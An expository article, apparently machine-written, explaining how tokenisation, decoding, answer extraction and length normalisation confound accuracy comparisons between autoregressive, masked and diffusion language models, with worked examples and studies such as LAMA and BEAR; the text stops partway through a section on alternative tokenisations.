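# Controlling tokenisation and decoding when comparing language models by answer accuracy

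## How tokenisation and decoding affect an accuracy score

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Researchers usually compare language models by giving them the same set of questions, called a benchmark, and reporting accuracy, the percentage of questions each model gets right. Tokenisation cuts each question into units before the model receives it, and decoding turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Both procedures vary between models and between tests, and either can change the score even when the model stays the same. Controlling them means designing a test so that a gap in accuracy reflects what the models can do.

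### What a tokeniser does

A token is a unit of text that a model reads and predicts, such as a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. The tokeniser is the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of tokens it can use. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the vector that represents it. If "dogs" is a single token, the model receives one vector for it, which does not directly show that the word contains "dog".

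Developers build most vocabularies by counting how often strings occur in a sample of text. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up whole and rare ones in pieces. The vocabulary therefore depends on the sample. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite*, a tokeniser based on web text is more likely to have an entry for the typo "teh" than one based on edited prose. The vocabulary also depends on rules that developers fix beforehand. Most tokenisers cut at spaces first, so "New York" cannot be one token. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "1337" into "133" and "7", while others split it into four digits. Many have separate entries for "hello" and for "hello" with a space in front. The vocabularies of the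 fourteen tokenisers in *TokSuite* range from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

Two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, tokenise the country name "Togo" differently. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports that the cased version, which keeps capital letters, splits the name into "To" and "##go" (the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word), while the uncased version, which first converts everything to lower case, keeps "togo" whole. This is probably because lower-casing counts all capitalisations of a word together, making "togo" frequent enough to get its own token. A test that allows only one-token answers can therefore accept this answer from the uncased model but not from the cased one, even though the split is no evidence of what either model has learned about West Africa.

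Tokenisers also affect what a model learns, not just how a test measures it. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture and data sources but different tokenisers. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, ran these models on a wide range of benchmarks and found that average scores spanned 4.5 percentage points. Scores on one analogy benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. Some of the spread may come from side effects of the tokeniser. A larger vocabulary needs more parameters, and because all fourteen models trained on the same number of tokens, those with longer tokens trained on more text. Part of the gap may therefore be a real difference in ability, which a good test should show.

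### From probabilities to an answer

Most language models are autoregressive: they write left to right, predicting each token from those before it. At each step the network computes a score z(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

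T is the temperature, a setting that the tester chooses. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

Decoding is the step from these probabilities to text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose that a test asks which country has Lomé as its capital, and that a model gives Togo a probability of 0.6, Benin 0.3 and Ghana 0.1, with each name a single token. Greedy decoding always returns Togo. Sampling at temperature T = 1 returns it in 60% of runs, at T = 0.5 in 78%, and at T = 2 in 47%. Sampling turns into greedy decoding as T approaches zero, and all tokens become equally likely as T grows very large. Temperature does not change the model's knowledge, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but it changes the score. A higher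 temperature can lower the score, as in this example, or raise it. If Benin had the 0.6 and Togo the 0.3, greedy decoding would always get the question wrong, and sampling at T = 1 would get it right in 30% of runs.

Benchmark testers often decode greedily because, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) notes, this avoids randomness and makes results easier to reproduce. However, greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token rather than of the whole sequence, as the definition in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states. The answer it produces can therefore depend on how the tokeniser splits words. Suppose a tokeniser splits country names in two. The model gives "Gu" a probability of 0.5, because several names begin that way, and the most probable of them continues with a probability of 0.4, giving it 0.20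 overall. "To" has a probability of only 0.4, but "go" follows it with a probability of 0.9, giving Togo 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "Gu" and ends on the less probable country. It would have picked Togo if the tokeniser had kept every name in one piece and the names had the same overall probabilities.

### Models that fill in masks

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each training text, replaced most of them with a mask token (a placeholder for the model to fill), and trained the model to recover the originals from the context on both sides. An autoregressive model, by contrast, can use only the context before the gap.

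A masked diffusion model extends this training so that it can generate whole texts. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA on texts with anywhere from almost none to all of their tokens masked. To generate an answer, the model starts with a row of mask tokens after the prompt. Each call to the model predicts a token for every masked position at once. A decoding rule then determines how many predictions to keep and which ones (*ReMaRL*, 2026); a common rule keeps those with the highest probabilities. The other positions stay masked for the next call, and the process repeats until no masks are left.

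Diffusion language models have settings that autoregressive models lack, including the number of steps and the canvas length, which is the number of positions given to the model before it starts to generate. Filling every position in one step is fast, but the model then predicts each token independently of the tokens chosen beside it. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "she sell", which mixes "she sells" with "they sell". Similarly, if "Togo" is two tokens, a single step could join the first half of one country's name to the second half of another's. The number of steps has a large effect on longer answers. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, fixed the canvas at 1,024 positions and found that the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream did poorly on mathematics and code with few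 steps and improved steadily as the number of steps rose.

Some diffusion language models do not use masks. Google's Gemma Diffusion starts from random tokens and revises them, according to Kuleshov and colleagues, so findings about mask tokens may not apply to it.

### One question, from prompt to score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark as a chain of functions. For a model m they write the score as

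S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D)))),

where D is the dataset, P the prompt format, I the inference procedure that produces the output, E the extraction and scoring, and A the averaging over questions. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so the score depends on the whole chain as well as on the model. The question about Lomé passes through at least six points where somebody has made a choice.

A single space in a prompt can change how it is split into tokens, and so change the model's answer. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2, an early autoregressive model, the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". With greedy decoding, GPT-2 correctly completed it with the one-eyed man who is king. They then added a space at the end of the prompt. GPT-2's usual token for "one" in mid-sentence includes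 the space before it, so the extra space produced a split that was rare in the training data. The probability of the right word fell from 0.98 to 0.0000005, and the completion became nonsense about "ills of the world". Adding a space after "Answer:" at the end of a prompt for the Lomé question would likewise change the model's input.

A correct answer such as "Togo" may take one prediction in one model and two in another, because their tokenisers split it differently.

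The tester also chooses how to pick tokens. Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity benchmark's paper specified sampling at temperature 1, but its released code used greedy decoding. For one of the ten models they tested, the two methods gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. They attribute this mainly to whether the model followed the required answer format, not to what it knew.

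Accuracy also depends on when the model stops generating. An autoregressive model stops when it produces a special end token, reaches a cap on the number of tokens, or writes a string that the tester has chosen as a stop signal. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only the cap. Accuracy was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, which cut off every response, and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. A bad stop signal can also cut off a response too early. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues ended generation at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced while still reasoning, before it had given an answer. The model scored zero with this stop signal, and 85.9% without it and with enough room to finish. For a diffusion model, the canvas length limits how long the response can be.

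If the model writes a full sentence about Lomé, a program still has to find the answer in it, a step called extraction. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses and applied three extraction rules to it. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is", gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

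The extracted answer is then matched against the key. The matching rule must settle whether "togo" in lower case or "the Togolese Republic" is correct, and, in mathematics, whether 18, $18 and 18.0 count as the same answer. Berriche and colleagues scored the same responses from one model at 0.3% when the response had to equal the key exactly and at 80.0% when it only had to begin with the key. Averaging can also distort the score. One benchmark left unreadable answers out of the count, so a model with two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, scored 100%.

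These are the extreme cases, and most models lose much less. Berriche and colleagues found a median change of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7 across the eight models whose scores depended on the extraction and matching rules. A 1.3-point change can still reverse the order of two models that are one point apart.

### When a choice becomes a confound

A confound is something other than the ability under test that changes the score and differs between the models compared. Suppose we test the cased and uncased versions of BERT on the sentence "Lomé is the capital of", followed by one mask token. Even if both have learned the fact equally well, only the uncased version can fill the mask with the whole name, because only its tokeniser keeps "Togo" as a single token. The confound is this difference in tokenisation. A misprint in the answer key that lowers every model's score by the same amount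 makes the test worse but is not a confound.

Using identical settings for every model does not solve this, because the same setting can affect models differently. The line-break signal left one of the ten models with empty responses. A placeholder in another benchmark's answer template interfered with four of the ten. A cap of 64 tokens allows more text from a model with long tokens than from a model that works in bytes. Berriche and colleagues reran their benchmarks under a standardised procedure designed to repair such mismatches and keep the settings fixed. Nine of the ten models then moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

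Researchers defend three main ways of handling tokenisation and decoding. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) restricts the test to one-token answers and takes the model's most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) do the same for diffusion models in *Masks Can Be Distracting*. Ideally, each correct answer is exactly one token in the tokeniser of every model compared. Wiland and colleagues instead use log-likelihood scoring, which accepts answers of any length and picks the candidate to which the model gives the highest log-probability, without having the model generate text. Berriche and colleagues build their standardised procedure mainly on free generation, in which the model writes its answer in its own words and a second language model extracts and judges it.

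## The case for one-token answers and greedy decoding

Researchers restrict a test to one-token answers so that a wrong answer can only mean that the model gave some other answer a higher probability. When an answer takes several tokens, a model can also fail because of how its tokeniser splits the word or because of the decoding settings the tester chose. Testers usually cannot avoid this by picking better-matched models because, as Altıntaş and colleagues note, it is hard to separate the effect of the tokeniser from those of architecture and training data in existing models. Testers therefore have to control for these factors in the test itself, which limits the questions they can use.

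### The LAMA probe

An early example is the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) probe, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. LAMA tests how many facts a model learned in training. Most of its facts consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The team wrote a template for each relation to turn its facts into sentences with a blank ("Dante was born in ___"), then had the model rank candidate tokens for the blank. An answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right object first. The largest part of the probe has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations.

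The six models in the study predict the missing token in different ways. For the two left-to-right models, the team read the probabilities at the position just before the blank. The two versions of ELMo each run one network forwards and another backwards, so the team averaged the two networks' probabilities. For the two sizes of BERT, they put a mask token in the blank. Because the blank holds exactly one token, each model produces one set of probabilities to compare.

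The team gave two reasons for allowing only one-token objects. First, longer answers require extra settings, such as how many partial answers to keep during the search, how to correct for length and how heavily to penalise repeated phrases. The team wrote that these settings "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". Two testers using different settings on the same model would get different scores, and neither score would be a better measure of the model's knowledge. Second, researchers had not yet settled how to generate several tokens from models that read in both directions. BERT's score would have depended on a decoding method that was still experimental, while the left-to-right models had a standard one.

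LAMA also restricts which tokens the models rank. ELMo had a vocabulary of about 800,000 tokens and BERT one of about 30,000. The more tokens a model has to rank, the more wrong ones can end up above the right one, so ELMo would have had the harder test. The team therefore ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared, and ignored any other token, even if a model ranked it highest. They left out the first GPT model partly because its vocabulary was all in lower case and did not fit the scheme.

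The larger BERT model ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts, compared with 18.3% for Transformer-XL, the better of the two left-to-right models, and 7.1% for the better ELMo model. Search settings and vocabulary size cannot explain these gaps, but training data might. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, including Wikipedia, and Transformer-XL on 103 million. Petroni and colleagues state that they compared finished models, not architectures.

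One-token answers do not solve every marking problem, either. BERT's first choice for an Australian politician's party was "Labour", which counts as an error because the answer key had "Labor". Its answer for the English bulldog, "dogs", also counts as an error because the key had the breed as a subclass of "dog".

Restricting answers to one token also doesn't control the wording of the question, which can be a large confound. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, reused LAMA to compare BERT with GPT-2, keeping the roughly 29,000 facts whose answers were single tokens for both. With LAMA's hand-written templates, the larger BERT scored 33.5% and the largest GPT-2 22.8%. The team then replaced the template's words with a short sequence of trained vectors, leaving the models unchanged, and the scores rose to 54.6% and 54.4%. Some of this gain may come from learning which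 answers are common, since the prompts were trained on similar facts. Even so, the gap between the models shrank from 10.7 points to 0.2, with one-token answers throughout.

### One set of probabilities, two answers

As the Togo example showed, greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer when the tokeniser splits it. This can also happen when the tokeniser splits only the wrong answers. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Uganda is", and a model gives a probability of 0.40 to Kampala, 0.35 to Nairobi and 0.25 to Nakuru, the last two being Kenyan cities. If each name is one token, greedy decoding returns the correct answer, Kampala.

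Now suppose that the tokeniser keeps Kampala whole but splits "Na" off the other two names. The piece "Na" has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so greedy decoding takes it. At the next step "irobi" has a probability of 0.35/0.60 = 0.58 and "kuru" has 0.42, so the answer is Nairobi. The model's answer has changed from right to wrong, although the probabilities of the three names are the same as before.

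The effect depends on the decoding procedure. This table gives the share of runs that return Kampala:

| Decoding | Every name is one token | "Na" is a separate token |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 2 | 37% | 45% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 46% | 31% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

At temperature T = 1, how a name is split into tokens makes no difference, because the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give the probability of the name. Any other temperature changes the probabilities separately at each step, so the result depends on how many tokens each name has and which names share a token. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to T = 0, is the extreme case. The design therefore pairs greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling but makes the result sensitive to the split, with one-token answers, which remove that sensitivity.

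The general argument is short. If an answer a consists of tokens t₁, …, tₙ after a prompt x, its probability is

P(a | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable answer when answers span several tokens. If every candidate answer is one token, there is only one step, and the token that greedy decoding picks is the most probable answer.

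The one-token condition applies to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Kampala was a single token under both tokenisers and still lost, because the wrong answers shared a piece. Checking the length of only the correct answers does not rule out this problem when the model can answer freely. Multiple-choice letters avoid it if A, B and C are all single tokens.

Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, made the same kind of change to real models, using a method that converts a model to a smaller vocabulary while keeping the probability of every text the same. In their worked example, the texts are strings of zeros and ones, and the model gives the token "00" a probability of 0.5 and "001" a probability of 0.3. Removing "001" from the vocabulary raises "00" to 0.8, because every text that used to start with the token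 "001" now starts with the token "00". "Na" gained its 0.60 in the same way.

They then cut the vocabularies of four models down to tokens of at most one, two, four or eight bytes. With single-byte tokens and greedy decoding, Llama 3.2's solution to a school mathematics problem changed from the second sentence on, but its final answer stayed the same. Across the GSM8K benchmark, the scores of three models changed by less than 1.5 points under any of the reduced vocabularies, while Falcon3-7B gained between 2.3 and 2.7 points. Some of this change may come from the conversion, which was slightly approximate in practice. The effects are small, probably because a long worked solution can reach the same number in many ways. A one-word answer doesn't allow this, so the case for controlling the split is strongest for short factual questions and for models whose scores are close together.

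### What drops out when the answer is one token

Models can need different numbers of steps to produce the same answer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for Fuyu and nine for early Llama models, so under greedy decoding Fuyu has to rank the right token first four times in a row and Llama nine times. The last tokens of a long word are usually easy to predict, so nine steps are not twice as hard as four, but nobody knows in advance how much harder they are. One-token answers avoid this problem because every model makes one prediction.

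A tester who scores whole answers adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Each is negative, so longer answers tend to score lower, and a common correction, length normalisation, divides the total by the number of tokens. In the Kampala example with "Na" split off, Kampala has the highest total, at −0.92 against −1.05 for Nairobi. Dividing by length leaves Kampala at −0.92 but raises Nairobi to −0.52 and Nakuru to −0.69, which puts the correct answer last. If every answer has one token, dividing by length doesn't change the scores.

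Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, isolated this effect by scoring models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. They tried 81 vocabularies, from 256 entries to about a million. When they scored the full text of each option, the models chose whichever option had the fewest tokens, and accuracy varied by up to a few points with the vocabulary. When they scored only the option letters, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 22.95% at every vocabulary size, because the models always chose the first option and it is correct that often.

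However, when models are weak, requiring them to answer with a letter removes the differences a comparison is meant to measure along with the confound. Schaeffer and Koyejo also scored 49 trained models with a range of tokenisers, and all of them were at chance on MMLU when they had to choose a letter.

Unlike greedy decoding, beam search keeps several partial answers at each step. In the Kampala example, a search that kept two candidates would have carried both "Kampala" and "Na" forward and compared the finished names, so it could have chosen Kampala. But the tester then has to choose how many candidates to keep. That number doesn't matter for a one-token answer, because the most probable candidate after one step is always the greedy answer. A penalty on repeated phrases in the output also has no effect on a one-token answer, because there is no earlier output to repeat.

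A model that fills masks can complete a two-token answer from the left, from the right or all at once. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, extended LAMA to longer answers in 23 languages. They did not know how many tokens each answer would have, so they tried every number of masks from one to five in English (up to ten in most other languages) and kept the version in which the model was most confident. They also compared ways of filling the masks. In their illustration, which asks for Barack Obama's profession, filling all the masks independently gives "United of president", working left to right gives "United State President", and starting with the most confident prediction gives "minister of cabinet".

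No single method was best. Independent filling did better than confidence-based filling in languages with plenty of training text, but not in languages with little. Using one method for all 23 languages would therefore have favoured some languages. With only one mask to fill, all three methods make the same first prediction.

Later models have the same difficulty. *CONTESTS* (2024) masked two neighbouring words, "authors James", in a news sentence, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave better completions when it filled the left mask first. *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect for LLaDA, the diffusion model trained from scratch. Methods that fill the most confident positions first can go wrong because the model may confidently predict the end-of-text token at the far end of the canvas before it has worked out the answer.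 Correcting for this raised the scores of some of these methods by more than ten points. On two sets of programming problems, the correction moved them ahead of a rival method. A detail of this kind could easily decide a comparison between LLaDA and another model.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 1,000 questions. If the tester samples one answer per question at T = 1, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so two runs of the same model will often differ by two points. Greedy decoding avoids this sampling noise because it gives the same answers each time. Averaging many sampled runs would also reduce the noise, but it would take many times the compute.

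### A one-token test for diffusion models

Piskorz and colleagues used this design to test whether masked diffusion models are better than autoregressive models at using information from across a long text. They explain that masked diffusion models should be better in theory because they process the whole input at once. The team compared LLaDA with Llama 3, an autoregressive model of similar architecture and size, and Dream with Qwen 2.5, the autoregressive model whose weights Dream's developers started from.

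Standard tests were of little use. In a common one, the model must find a sentence hidden in a long text, but LLaDA already scores 100% on this when the text is no longer than those it was trained on. The team needed a harder test that was still short enough for Dream, which was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens.

Each question has three options, labelled A, B and C. In one question, the options are "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", and the answer is B because the rule is to choose the adjective. The prompt never states the rule, so the model has to infer it from solved examples. There are eight word tasks of this kind, with rules such as choosing the verb, the animal or the capitalised word. The prompt mixes the useful examples with distractors from one of two number tasks, choosing the largest or the smallest of three numbers. Pairing each word task with each number task gives 16 combinations,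 each with 1,000 test questions.

The distractors also act as a control. They have the same layout as the word examples and end in the same letters, so they show the answer format no matter where the useful examples are. If the model's accuracy falls when the useful examples are far away, confusion about the format is unlikely to be the cause.

The team put each answer in square brackets, as in "Answer: [B]", to avoid the tokenisation problems that spaces cause. An autoregressive model received a prompt ending in "Answer: [" and generated one token. A diffusion model received a prompt containing the whole line, with a single mask between the brackets, and filled in the mask. Both decoded greedily. The team then compared the decoded text with the answer key as a string, so it did not matter if two models used different token IDs for the letter B.

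This setup leaves one small difference between the inputs to the two kinds of model. The diffusion model's input includes the closing bracket and full stop after the mask, which show that the answer ends there, while the autoregressive model's input does not. The autoregressive model has already processed dozens of one-letter answers by this point, so the extra hint probably gives the diffusion model little advantage.

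Piskorz and colleagues write that they chose answers of one token in every tokeniser to study how models process context "without being confounded by the effect of tokenisation and/or decoding schemes". They add that this matters especially for diffusion models, because the number of masks can be "a strong prior about the answer". If Kampala is one token and Nairobi two, a prompt with two masks all but rules out Kampala, whichever country the prompt names. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) tested BERT-like models on multiple-choice questions, and its main setup matches the number of masks to the length of the reference answer. Because this reveals something about the answer, the study also ran versions with a fixed 4, 8 or 16 masks for every question. An autoregressive model gets no comparable hint, so setting the number of masks from the reference answer helps only the masked model. If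 all the options are one token long, a single mask fits each of them equally well.

A one-token answer also has a single score inside the network, so the team could calculate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced it without first choosing the order in which to decode a longer answer.

Restricting answers to one token can change the questions. In one later experiment, the team used AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, and dropped the category "Science and Technology" so that every remaining label was a single token.

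### What the single-mask tests found

The design is meant to isolate how models use context, not to rank them by general ability. The main comparisons are within a model, on the same questions, with only the arrangement of the prompt changed. If a leftover formatting quirk lowered Dream's score by five points in every arrangement, the drop from near to far would be the same, but Dream's ranking against Llama 3 could change.

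In the main experiment, each prompt contained a block of 10 useful examples and 40 distractors, with the test question at the end. The team moved the block through the prompt and kept everything else in the same order. Accuracy depended on the block's position for all the models. The diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, did best when the block came immediately before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as it moved further away. Autoregressive models often also do well when the useful material is at the very beginning, but the diffusion models showed no strong advantage there.

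The decline could come from a bias towards the end of the prompt or towards whatever is close to the mask. To find out which, the team moved the test question, with its mask, to other places in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the useful examples were near the mask, wherever the mask was, so the bias is towards nearby context. Dream also did better when the examples were to the left of the mask, perhaps because it started from a left-to-right model. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the general bias comes from training, which gives extra weight to texts with only a few masked tokens, where the neighbouring words are usually enough to fill the gap.

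Measurements of influence inside the network only partly agree with the accuracy results. Both show that nearby examples matter most, but influence also rises at the beginning of the prompt for every model, including the diffusion models, whose accuracy showed no such rise. An input can evidently influence the answer's score without making the answer more accurate. Influence is also spread more evenly in the diffusion models, particularly those without instruction training, than in the autoregressive models.

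In a second set of tasks, the models labelled points in space as "Above" or "Below" after seeing labelled examples. Accuracy again fell when the most relevant examples were far from the question, and fell more for the autoregressive models than for the diffusion models. Both kinds of model therefore favour nearby context, though diffusion training seems to weaken this tendency on these tasks.

The one clear exception is LLaDA-MoE, a related diffusion model that uses only part of its network for each token. Its base version showed almost no effect of position, although its instruction-trained version did. The team guesses that the difference comes from training on longer texts, of up to about 8,000 tokens, which makes these prompts short by comparison. The base version was also much less accurate overall when the team moved the question around, and a model that makes little use of the examples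 has less accuracy to lose when they are far away.

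## The case for scoring answers of any length

Piskorz and colleagues could choose answer labels that every tokeniser keeps whole. Someone testing a model's knowledge of the world has less choice, because the correct answer may be Kyrgyzstan or Bandar Seri Begawan, which a tokeniser may split. The tester can still keep every question by scoring the candidate answers by log-likelihood and correcting for how each tokeniser splits them.

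### What the one-token rule discards

Wiland and colleagues checked 194 names of United Nations member countries to see how many a one-token test would exclude. The cased version of BERT splits 32% of them and the uncased version 27%. RoBERTa splits 88%, which would leave about 23 countries. On LAMA, the one-token rule removes an average of 31.73% of the questions in each relation for XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, and 62.86% for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, it removes 89.76% of questions asking for a capital and every question about the instrument a musician plays. Comparing several models removes more questions, because each answer must be a single token in every model's tokeniser.

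The RoBERTa figures probably overstate the problem. RoBERTa uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues lost only about 15% of LAMA's facts when they required one-token answers for both BERT and GPT-2. The likely explanation is the space before a word. The vocabulary has separate entries for words with and without it, and many names are single tokens only with the space, so a count that leaves it out finds more split names than there would be in the middle of a sentence. BERT's tokeniser discards spaces, so its figures aren't affected.

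Even the smaller losses matter, because they bias the sample towards common names. Tokenisers keep frequent words whole, so most of the remaining answers are names that appear often in text, and models have had more chances to learn facts about them. If one model knows more rare facts than another, a one-token test will mostly miss the difference.

The rule can also greatly change what a set of questions tests. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, because Wikidata lists many small islands near it. For XLM-RoBERTa, the rule removes 74.46% of the continent questions, probably because the model's tokeniser splits "Antarctica".

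The loss also varies between languages. Jiang and colleagues found that five tokens were enough for more than 90% of the names in English, French, Dutch and Spanish, but tokenisers tend to split words into more pieces in languages with less training text. More than 75% of the facts in their source involve names of several tokens. When these were included, accuracy stayed below 15% even in English, while earlier studies of one-token answers had reported over 30%. The models and the facts also differed, so longer answers may explain only part of the drop.

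### Scoring a whole statement

BEAR, a test by Wiland and colleagues, has 7,731 facts and doesn't limit the length of an answer. Most questions come with a fixed list of 5 to 25 candidates. The method puts each candidate into a template to make a statement, such as "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu." It then scores each statement by its log-likelihood, which for a left-to-right model is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and takes the highest-scoring statement as the model's answer. In the paper's illustration, Kampala scores −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8, so the model gets the question right. The longest name comes second, which shows that extra tokens don't have to lower a score much. The rest of the name is easy to predict after "Bandar Seri", and a token with a probability near one barely changes the total.

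This procedure avoids the greedy-decoding error that arose when the tokeniser split "Na" off Nairobi and Nakuru. It compares complete names, so Kampala keeps its probability of 0.40 against Nairobi's 0.35 however the tokeniser splits them. Each model ranks the same candidates by its own log-probabilities, and the tester compares how often each model ranks the correct candidate first, not the log-probabilities themselves.

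Wiland and colleagues could therefore run 22 very different models on the same questions. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 66.9%, compared with 4.7% for random guessing. With 355 million parameters each, RoBERTa scored 21.5% and GPT-2 scored 19.0%. The tester still has to choose the wording. BERT's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of" a country to a phrase about its "governmental seat", but the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not drop.

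### Sentence scores for masked models

BERT and RoBERTa don't directly give the probability of a sentence, because multiplying their predictions for masked tokens doesn't produce it. The tester also has to set the number of masks in a gap, so Jiang and colleagues tried several numbers. To choose between the results, they tried both the sum of the log-probabilities and that sum divided by the number of masks. A fixed list of candidates makes this search unnecessary, because the tester already knows which tokens each candidate contains.

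The usual substitute for a sentence's log-likelihood is its pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar and colleagues studied in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). The method masks one token at a time, records the log-probability that the model gives to the original token, and adds up the results:

PLL(S) = Σ log p(sₜ | all the other tokens in S).

Salazar and colleagues used this score to choose between candidate outputs of speech recognition and translation systems. It worked at least as well as log-likelihoods from GPT-2.

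However, the score favours words that the tokeniser splits. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "The traveler lost the souvenir", where BERT's tokeniser splits the last word into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". When the method masks "so", the other two pieces stay visible, and hardly anything else fits in front of them. Each piece is easy to predict from the other two, so the word gets a high score even if the model would give it a low probability based on the rest of the sentence. The model can predict a one-token word such as "gift" only from the other words in the sentence.

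Kauf and Ivanova's correction masks both the piece being scored and the later pieces of the same word. For "souvenir", the model predicts "so" without seeing the rest of the word, then "##uven" after "so", then "##ir" after both, with the other words of the sentence always visible. Kauf and Ivanova also tried masking the whole word at every step, but this penalises split words too heavily, because the model has to guess "##ir" without seeing "so" or "##uven".

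They tested the three versions on 782 pairs of short sentences. Under the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to score higher, the opposite of what happens with GPT-2. With the correction, they tended to score lower, as expected, and BERT's scores agreed much more closely with GPT-2's.

The number of masks still shows the model how many tokens a word has, which, as Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge, limits the words that could fit. BERT therefore scores a one-token capital and a three-token capital from slightly different inputs, while a left-to-right model scores both from the same input.

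BEAR uses the corrected method and adds up the scores of all the tokens in the statement. Scoring only the answer's tokens would be faster, but Wiland and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy significantly. This is probably because a masked model's probability for "Uganda" also depends on which capital the sentence names, so scoring the rest of the sentence adds evidence that the answer's score lacks. LAMA scores only the answer's single token, so it may underestimate what masked models know.

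### Dividing by length

The sum of the log-probabilities answers a clear question: how probable is this string? But it tends to favour short candidates, which is the reason for length normalisation. Testers can measure length in tokens, characters or bytes. (An English letter takes one byte.)

Suppose option 1 has a log-probability of −4.0, with 2 tokens and 8 bytes, and option 2 has −5.4, with 3 tokens and 9 bytes. Suppose also that another tokeniser splits option 2 into 2 tokens without changing its total probability.

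| Score | Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −4.0 | −5.4 | Option 1 |
| Per byte | −0.5 | −0.6 | Option 1 |
| Per token, option 2 in 3 tokens | −2.0 | −1.8 | Option 2 |
| Per token, option 2 in 2 tokens | −2.0 | −2.7 | Option 1 |

Dividing by the number of tokens makes the answer depend on the tokeniser, even though each option's probability under the model is the same in every row. The sum and the per-byte score don't change when the tokeniser splits option 2 differently.

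Dividing by bytes can also bias the comparison. If option 2 had the same log-probability but 12 bytes, its per-byte score would be −0.45 and it would win. Any averaging benefits long words with predictable endings. Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with "souvenir", where "##ir" is almost certain after the first two pieces, so it raises the word's average without making the word any more likely. They recommend summing token log-probabilities, which generally gave higher accuracy on BEAR than averaging them.

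That recommendation suits short names better than long sentences. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) reports that dividing by length changes LLaMA 2's accuracy by about 19 points on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. A tester who scores whole answers therefore has to decide whether to normalise by length, and has to report that choice.

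### One string, many tokenisations

A tokeniser normally splits a string in one standard way, but the model also gives some probability to other splits. "Togo" might be one token, or "To" and "go", or four single letters, and all of these produce the same text. Vieira and colleagues count 78 ways to build "Hello, world" from GPT-2's vocabulary. The probability that a model writes a string is the sum over all its splits:

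P(string) = Σ P(split), over every token sequence that spells the string.

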